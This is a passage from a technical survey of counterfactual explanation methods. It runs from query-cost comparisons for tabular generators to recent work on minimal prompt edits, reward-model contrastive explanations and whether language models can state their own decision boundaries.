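| DiCoFlex and DiCE | over 10 | 0.001 | fewer than 360 |
| PAR and LiCE, Adult | 17.7 | 0.20 | about 210 |
| PAR with local search and LiCE, German Credit | 2.93 | 1.02 | about 1,900 |
| PAR and PROPLACE, Adult | 0.35 | 0.20 | about 23,000 |
| MCCE (first version) and DiCE, Adult | 0.16 | 2.4 | never |

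PROPLACE, another optimisation method in Sabu and colleagues' comparison, was faster than PAR with local search on all three datasets. Whether a generator is far faster than search therefore depends on which search it replaces.

The time a generator saves also depends on whose measurements of the search are used. On the Adult data, DiCE took 0.16 seconds per explanation in the MCCE tests but 18.4 seconds in the PAR tests. A generator that takes an hour to train would have to produce nearly 22,000 explanations to make up that hour at the first speed, but only about 200 at the second. DiCE has several versions, the computers and classifiers differ, and Sabu and colleagues took the baseline times from LiCE's timing table, so their speed ratios are rough estimates.

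When queries are the main constraint, the reinforcement-learning method is worth training only if it will produce many explanations. Training takes 100,000 steps with 128 proposals each, or 12.8 million queries, even if the explainer stores the model's answers for the original inputs. A MACEM search takes about 5,100 queries, so it reaches that total after roughly 2,500 explanations. GeCo tests 15,000 to 63,000 candidates per explanation and reaches it after between 200 and 850.

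For handwritten digits, Samoilescu and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps. With the same batch size, this is 38.4 million queries, enough for nearly 50,000 prototype searches of 777 queries each. The old search without a prototype would have used 38.4 million queries on five images.

DiCoFlex needs far fewer queries because the model labels the training data only once. Labelling the 32,561 records in Samoilescu and colleagues' version of the Adult data takes fewer queries than seven MACEM searches. But DiCoFlex gets no information about how the model behaves between those records, and it can't find a boundary that lies far from all of them.

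### When the model changes

A bank that retrains its loan model every month also needs a new generator every month. If each generator has to produce 2,500 explanations to make up for the queries used to train it, a bank that refuses 1,000 people a month would use fewer queries with MACEM.

How much needs retraining for a new model depends on the method. The autoencoder in the 2021 method learns only from the data, so it can be kept, but the actor and critic have to learn the new model's responses. DiCoFlex needs new labels and a new flow. PAR needs a new generator even when users change the list of fixed features, though it can train one on samples from its circuits without the original data. The first version of MCCE needs no retraining, because its trees describe only the data and the model is used at the final check. The revised version samples more efficiently, but its trees have to be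 refitted for each new model, which is quick.

Sabu and colleagues report that when the classifier changes, PAR's counterfactuals remain valid more often than LiCE's, which often fail. This is plausible because PAR's counterfactuals are further inside the accepted class.

An outdated generator can produce counterfactuals that are invalid or that require more change than necessary. Suppose it learned to send applicant A to (0.85, 0.4), just past the boundary. If the bank tightens the loan formula by changing its constant from −2 to −2.4, the score at that point falls to −0.3, and a single query shows that the counterfactual is no longer valid. If the bank instead relaxes the constant to −1, the counterfactual still passes this check, but the nearest point on the boundary is now (0.4, 0.2), so A would have to change more than twice as much as necessary to follow it.

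## Minimal edits for language models, 2024–2026

Most of the methods so far change numbers or categories to explain models that choose between a few classes. A large language model is a neural network that writes a response to a text, called the prompt. A counterfactual for it is an edited prompt that leads to a different response. The smallest such edit is harder to find than the smallest change to a loan application.

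A search can change a numeric feature such as income by 0.01, but in a prompt it has to replace whole words. If it replaces three words in a 20-word prompt and considers 10,000 candidates for each, it has about 10^15 edited prompts to choose from. Most of them are gibberish, the textual equivalent of an implausible applicant. Each query also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to write a whole response. When that response is free text, there is no predicted class for the edit to change.

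Earlier text-editing methods avoided this last problem because they explained classifiers. MiCE (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2021) fine-tuned a model to fill gaps in a text and looked for a small edit that changed the classifier's label. Polyjuice (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to write fluent variants of a sentence. The user chose the type of edit, such as a negation.

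### A score instead of a class

Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, replace the class with a score that the user chooses. Luss and Dhurandhar had also worked on CEM. The new method needs only query access, and looks for the edited prompt x that minimises

f(x0, x) subject to g(x0, M(x0), M(x)) ≥ t

Here M(x) is the language model's response to x, and t is a threshold. The function f counts how many times the search has hidden a segment of the prompt and refilled it. A smaller language model, the infiller, refills each segment with words that fit the surrounding text, which helps keep the prompt fluent. The score g measures how much the new response differs from the original in the respect the user cares about.

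Luss and colleagues tried three scores. For contradiction, a separate model estimates the probability that the new response contradicts the original one, minus the probability that the original contradicts itself. For preference, another model estimates how much more helpful the original response is than the new one. For summaries of documents, the score is

0.2·a + 0.8·(1 − b)

where a is the similarity of the two prompts and b that of the two responses, both measured by the word sequences they share. This score favours a changed response over a similar prompt. An edit with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 scores 0.74, while a completely different document with a completely different summary scores 0.8. Only f, the count of edits, keeps the search close to the original.

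In one example, a language model answered a question about right-wing conservatism by calling political trends complex. When the prompt asked only about conservatism, the model gave the opposite answer. The explanation is short and anyone can rerun it. But the scoring model determines whether the two answers contradict each other, so validity now depends on that model as well as the one being explained.

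### Spending a limited number of queries

The simpler of the two search algorithms, m-CELL, divides the prompt into segments of one to three words. It refills each segment in turn, queries the language model with every variant, and keeps the variant with the best score. It repeats this with the remaining segments until a score reaches the threshold. With one-word segments, a 20-word prompt can take 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 queries, and a 400-word article can take 80,200. Three-word segments reduce the article's total to about 9,000.

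As printed, the pseudocode for m-CELL also compares each new response with the response to the latest edited prompt, not the original prompt. After several edits, a response could contradict the one before it and still agree with the response to the original prompt.

The main algorithm, CELL, works within a budget of queries:

1. Create a set of starting prompts, or seeds, some by editing the original prompt and others by editing prompts from earlier passes.
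2. Make several variants of each seed by refilling one more random segment, query the language model with them, and score the responses. Stop if a score reaches the threshold.
3. Keep the best variants as new seeds, half as many as before, and make twice as many variants of each.
4. When few seeds remain, begin another pass. When the budget runs out, return the best prompt found.

Suppose a pass has 72 queries and eight seeds. Each seed gets three variants, the best four of those 24 variants get six each, and the best two of the next 24 get 12 each. The search therefore tries many different edits at first and later concentrates on the promising ones, whereas m-CELL commits to one edit after every round.

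Luss and colleagues tested both algorithms on 500 prompts about moral questions. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with m-CELL's figure first. Edit distance is the number of words changed, added or removed, divided by the length of the original prompt.

| Score | Words per segment | Validity | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 1 | 85% / 89% | 0.12 / 0.16 |
| Preference | 2 | 90% / 95% | 0.19 / 0.21 |
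| Preference | 3 | 88% / 95% | 0.25 / 0.29 |
| Contradiction | 1 | 56% / 58% | 0.17 / 0.19 |
| Contradiction | 2 | 59% / 71% | 0.25 / 0.26 |
| Contradiction | 3 | 54% / 68% | 0.34 / 0.32 |

CELL found more counterfactuals than m-CELL, usually with slightly larger edits. Results for the 70B version of the model were similar. Average preference scores were also close, at 0.32 to 0.35 for CELL and 0.31 to 0.32 for m-CELL. The query budget matters more for long inputs. On news articles, the number of queries CELL used levelled off as the articles grew longer, while m-CELL scaled so badly that Luss and colleagues stopped each search after two minutes.

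They also compared CELL with a method that needs much less computation, which asks Llama 3.1 8B to edit the prompt so that the response will contradict the original. The new response contradicted the original in 75% to 85% of cases with CELL, but in only 12% to 15% with the other method. This is partly because CELL can try many edits, while the other method gets a single attempt. The judge may also have favoured CELL, because it was a classifier of the same type as the one CELL uses for its score. A judge that compared the edited prompts chose CELL's as closer to the original meaning in 51–61% of cases and the other method's in 36–48%.

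### When the same prompt gives different responses

Unlike a loan model, which gives the same applicant the same score every time, a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so its response may change even when the prompt does not. CELL evaluates each edit using a single response, so it may attribute to the edit a difference that arose by chance.

In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) explain a property of many responses instead of one. They ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times on GPT-2, and a classifier rated the mood of each story. The average rating was negative. Without the word "horrible" it was positive, although many of the stories were still gloomy. "Horrible" therefore explains the negative average, but a user who wanted almost no gloomy stories would need a different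 explanation, and there might not be one.

The algorithm replaces one word or sentence at a time with underscores and samples new responses. If the score falls below a threshold, that element is an explanation. The algorithm then tries combinations of the remaining elements, smallest first. An explanation is minimal here if hiding only part of it would not bring the score below the threshold, which is a weaker requirement than being the smallest possible edit.

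The case study on political leaning used 10 responses per variant and counted a headline's articles as right-leaning if at least half were. With so few responses, chance alone can produce false explanations. Suppose 60% of the articles for a 20-word headline lean right, and no single word has any effect. Each word would still have a 17% chance of appearing to bring the count below five, so the algorithm would find about three false explanations on average. If 80% of the articles lean right, the chance of at least one false explanation is about 12%. For toxic responses, which are rare, Goethals and colleagues used 100 samples per variant, so testing every word of a 20-word prompt takes 2,000 responses before the algorithm tests any combinations.

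### Random and directed rewrites for reward models

Developers train many language models using a reward model, which scores responses by how much people would like them. A single score means little, but the reward model's ranking of two responses to the same prompt is a decision that an edit can flip. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses this ranking to compare random and directed changes to text.

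The method uses 15 attributes, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each one, OpenAI's GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in a response and rewrites the text around them, making the preferred response worse in that respect or the rejected response better. The reward model then scores the rewrite, which is a counterfactual if it reverses the ranking. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote 15 random variants of each response without being given an attribute.

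They explained the rankings of three reward models on 150 comparisons from each of three datasets. The table shows how often at least one of the 15 rewrites reversed the ranking, with random rewrites first and directed ones second.

| Dataset | By changing the preferred response | By changing the rejected response | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 64% / 76% | 38% / 85% | 22% / 69% |
| Helpfulness | 84% / 81% | 23% / 98% | 21% / 80% |
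| HelpSteer2 | 86% / 83% | 5% / 39% | 4% / 33% |

Random rewrites were about as good as directed ones at making the preferred response lose, presumably because most careless changes make a good answer worse. However, they rarely made a rejected response win, and Polyjuice had the same weakness on the two datasets where Jiang and colleagues tested it. The directed rewrites also stayed closer to the original meaning on all three datasets, though they differed less from one another.

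These results don't show that the named attributes caused the improvement, because GPT-4o was also told whether to make the response better or worse in the directed rewrites, but not in the random ones. A fairer baseline would have prompted it for 15 better or worse versions without naming an attribute. Neither method searches as MACEM does, since both produce all their rewrites without using the reward model's scores to choose the next one. They therefore need only 30 reward-model queries per comparison, but they can miss a flip that a few more steps would have found.

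The explanations showed that one of the three reward models was especially sensitive to harmful content, and it was the only one whose training had included the harmlessness data. Strangely, when a user asked about betting on dog fights, the same model gave a cautious answer a higher score after GPT-4o had made the answer disrespectful. Jiang and colleagues found similar behaviour in two larger reward models. However, a rewrite that is meant to be less helpful may also be shorter or vaguer, so a flipped preference alone doesn't prove that helpfulness was the reason.

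He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, tested such reasons in both directions. If a reward model favours a behaviour, adding it to the lower-scoring response should raise the score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one should lower it. They used the results of this test to train a language model to name behaviours that pass it, so that the model could explain new comparisons in one pass, like an amortised generator. Even so, only 38% to 48% of its explanations passed both parts, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o and 19% to 23% for Jiang and colleagues' method.

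### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

The cheapest way to explain a language model is to ask it what would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether the replies are valid and minimal. They used three prediction tasks with few enough possible inputs to try every one:

- whether a person earns more than $50,000, given age and education (1,920 inputs)
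- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 inputs)
- whether a patient has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 inputs)

Mayne and colleagues used a template to turn each record into sentences. They tested seven language models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Each model first made a prediction for every input, which gave the researchers its complete decision boundary. They then asked the model to revise each input so that its prediction would change. One version of the prompt allowed any revision that did this, while the other required the smallest possible change and explained how to measure it.

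Distances are Gower distances, which run from 0 to 1. The excess distance is the distance to the model's counterfactual minus the distance to the nearest real counterfactual. The table shows the average excess distance over valid counterfactuals for each of the seven models.

| Task | Request | Validity | Excess distance | Exactly minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any change | 97% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
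| Income | Smallest change | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House prices | Any change | 96% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| House prices | Smallest change | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | Any change | 98% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest change | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

When any change would do, the models nearly always flipped their predictions but changed the inputs much more than necessary. An excess of 0.36 is like moving one of the four features across its whole range and another almost halfway. To make a house expensive, o3 chose the largest possible one, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of rooms and floors, in 46% of cases. For applicant A, a comparable answer would be to raise both income and savings by 3. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little to flip the prediction, like telling A to raise income by 0.9. The low excess distances in these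 rows cover only the minority of answers that did flip it, and many of those were for inputs that started close to the boundary.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. Random variation in the predictions explains little, because 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed counterfactuals still failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. Poor arithmetic isn't the main reason either, because the three models that reason before answering picked the nearest of four houses at least 98% of the time but did no better overall at finding minimal counterfactuals. In 30 reasoning transcripts, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer to the revised input, and it often wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model. Instructing it to make such predictions raised its validity on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

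A later study of ordinary text seems more encouraging. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families for minimal edits to film reviews and to short texts that did or did not support a given statement. Edits by the largest models (70 and 72 billion parameters) flipped the models' own predictions in 82% to 96% of cases, compared with 3% to 55% for the smallest (1 and 1.5 billion). Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to this rate.

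The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" is an obvious way to make a review positive, but nothing in a house's description shows where a model's $1.5 million threshold lies. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how close each edited text was to the original, but didn't compare the edit with the smallest one that would have worked, which is unknown. The two largest models typically changed between a tenth and a quarter of the text, so many of their edits may have been larger than necessary.

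Their results also show that edits that look more sensible to people can reveal less about the model. When the models had to list the words behind their prediction and then edit only those, the edits were usually smaller and overlapped more with passages that people had marked as important. For the largest models, however, these edits often flipped the prediction less reliably than edits made in the same conversation as the prediction.

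Neither study included a model released after April 2025, so newer models may do better. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) reports that quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its weights with less precision, generally made self-generated counterfactuals less valid and less fluent, especially in small models.

### Running the edit instead of trusting the answer

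A model that only states its own counterfactual provides no evidence that it is valid or minimal. One new query can check validity, if it is made in a fresh conversation where the earlier answer can't influence the result. Checking that the counterfactual is minimal requires evidence about every closer input. Mayne and colleagues could get this by querying all 1,600 to 1,936 inputs in a task, which takes fewer queries than a single MACEM search and reveals the nearest counterfactual for every input. Free text has too many closer edits to try them all, so an external search such as CELL can show that an edit works and that the smaller ones it tried did not, but it can't prove that no smaller edit exists.

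Language models can still be useful for suggesting edits. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (Tabei, 2026) uses one to propose changes to tabular data and tests them on the separate classifier being explained. A tree search selects which earlier proposal to develop next, favouring those that have led to good results and those it has rarely tried. With three proposals per call, 30 calls to the language model produce at most 90 candidates for the classifier to check. On four datasets, the method found more distinct counterfactuals than DiCE or Growing Spheres, although DiCE changed fewer features and took less time. The methods had different budgets, so the comparison is weak evidence of which is more efficient.

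Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, use a language model to investigate unexpected behaviour in another one. The investigator tries 5 to 15 edits to a prompt, looking for informative edits rather than the smallest ones. In the main evaluation, it collects 30 responses to each edit. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30.

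Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model has an advantage in predicting its own behaviour. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would affect their own responses and each other's. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. The experiment therefore showed no sign that either model had information about its own decisions that an outsider with the same experimental results would lack, though larger models may differ.
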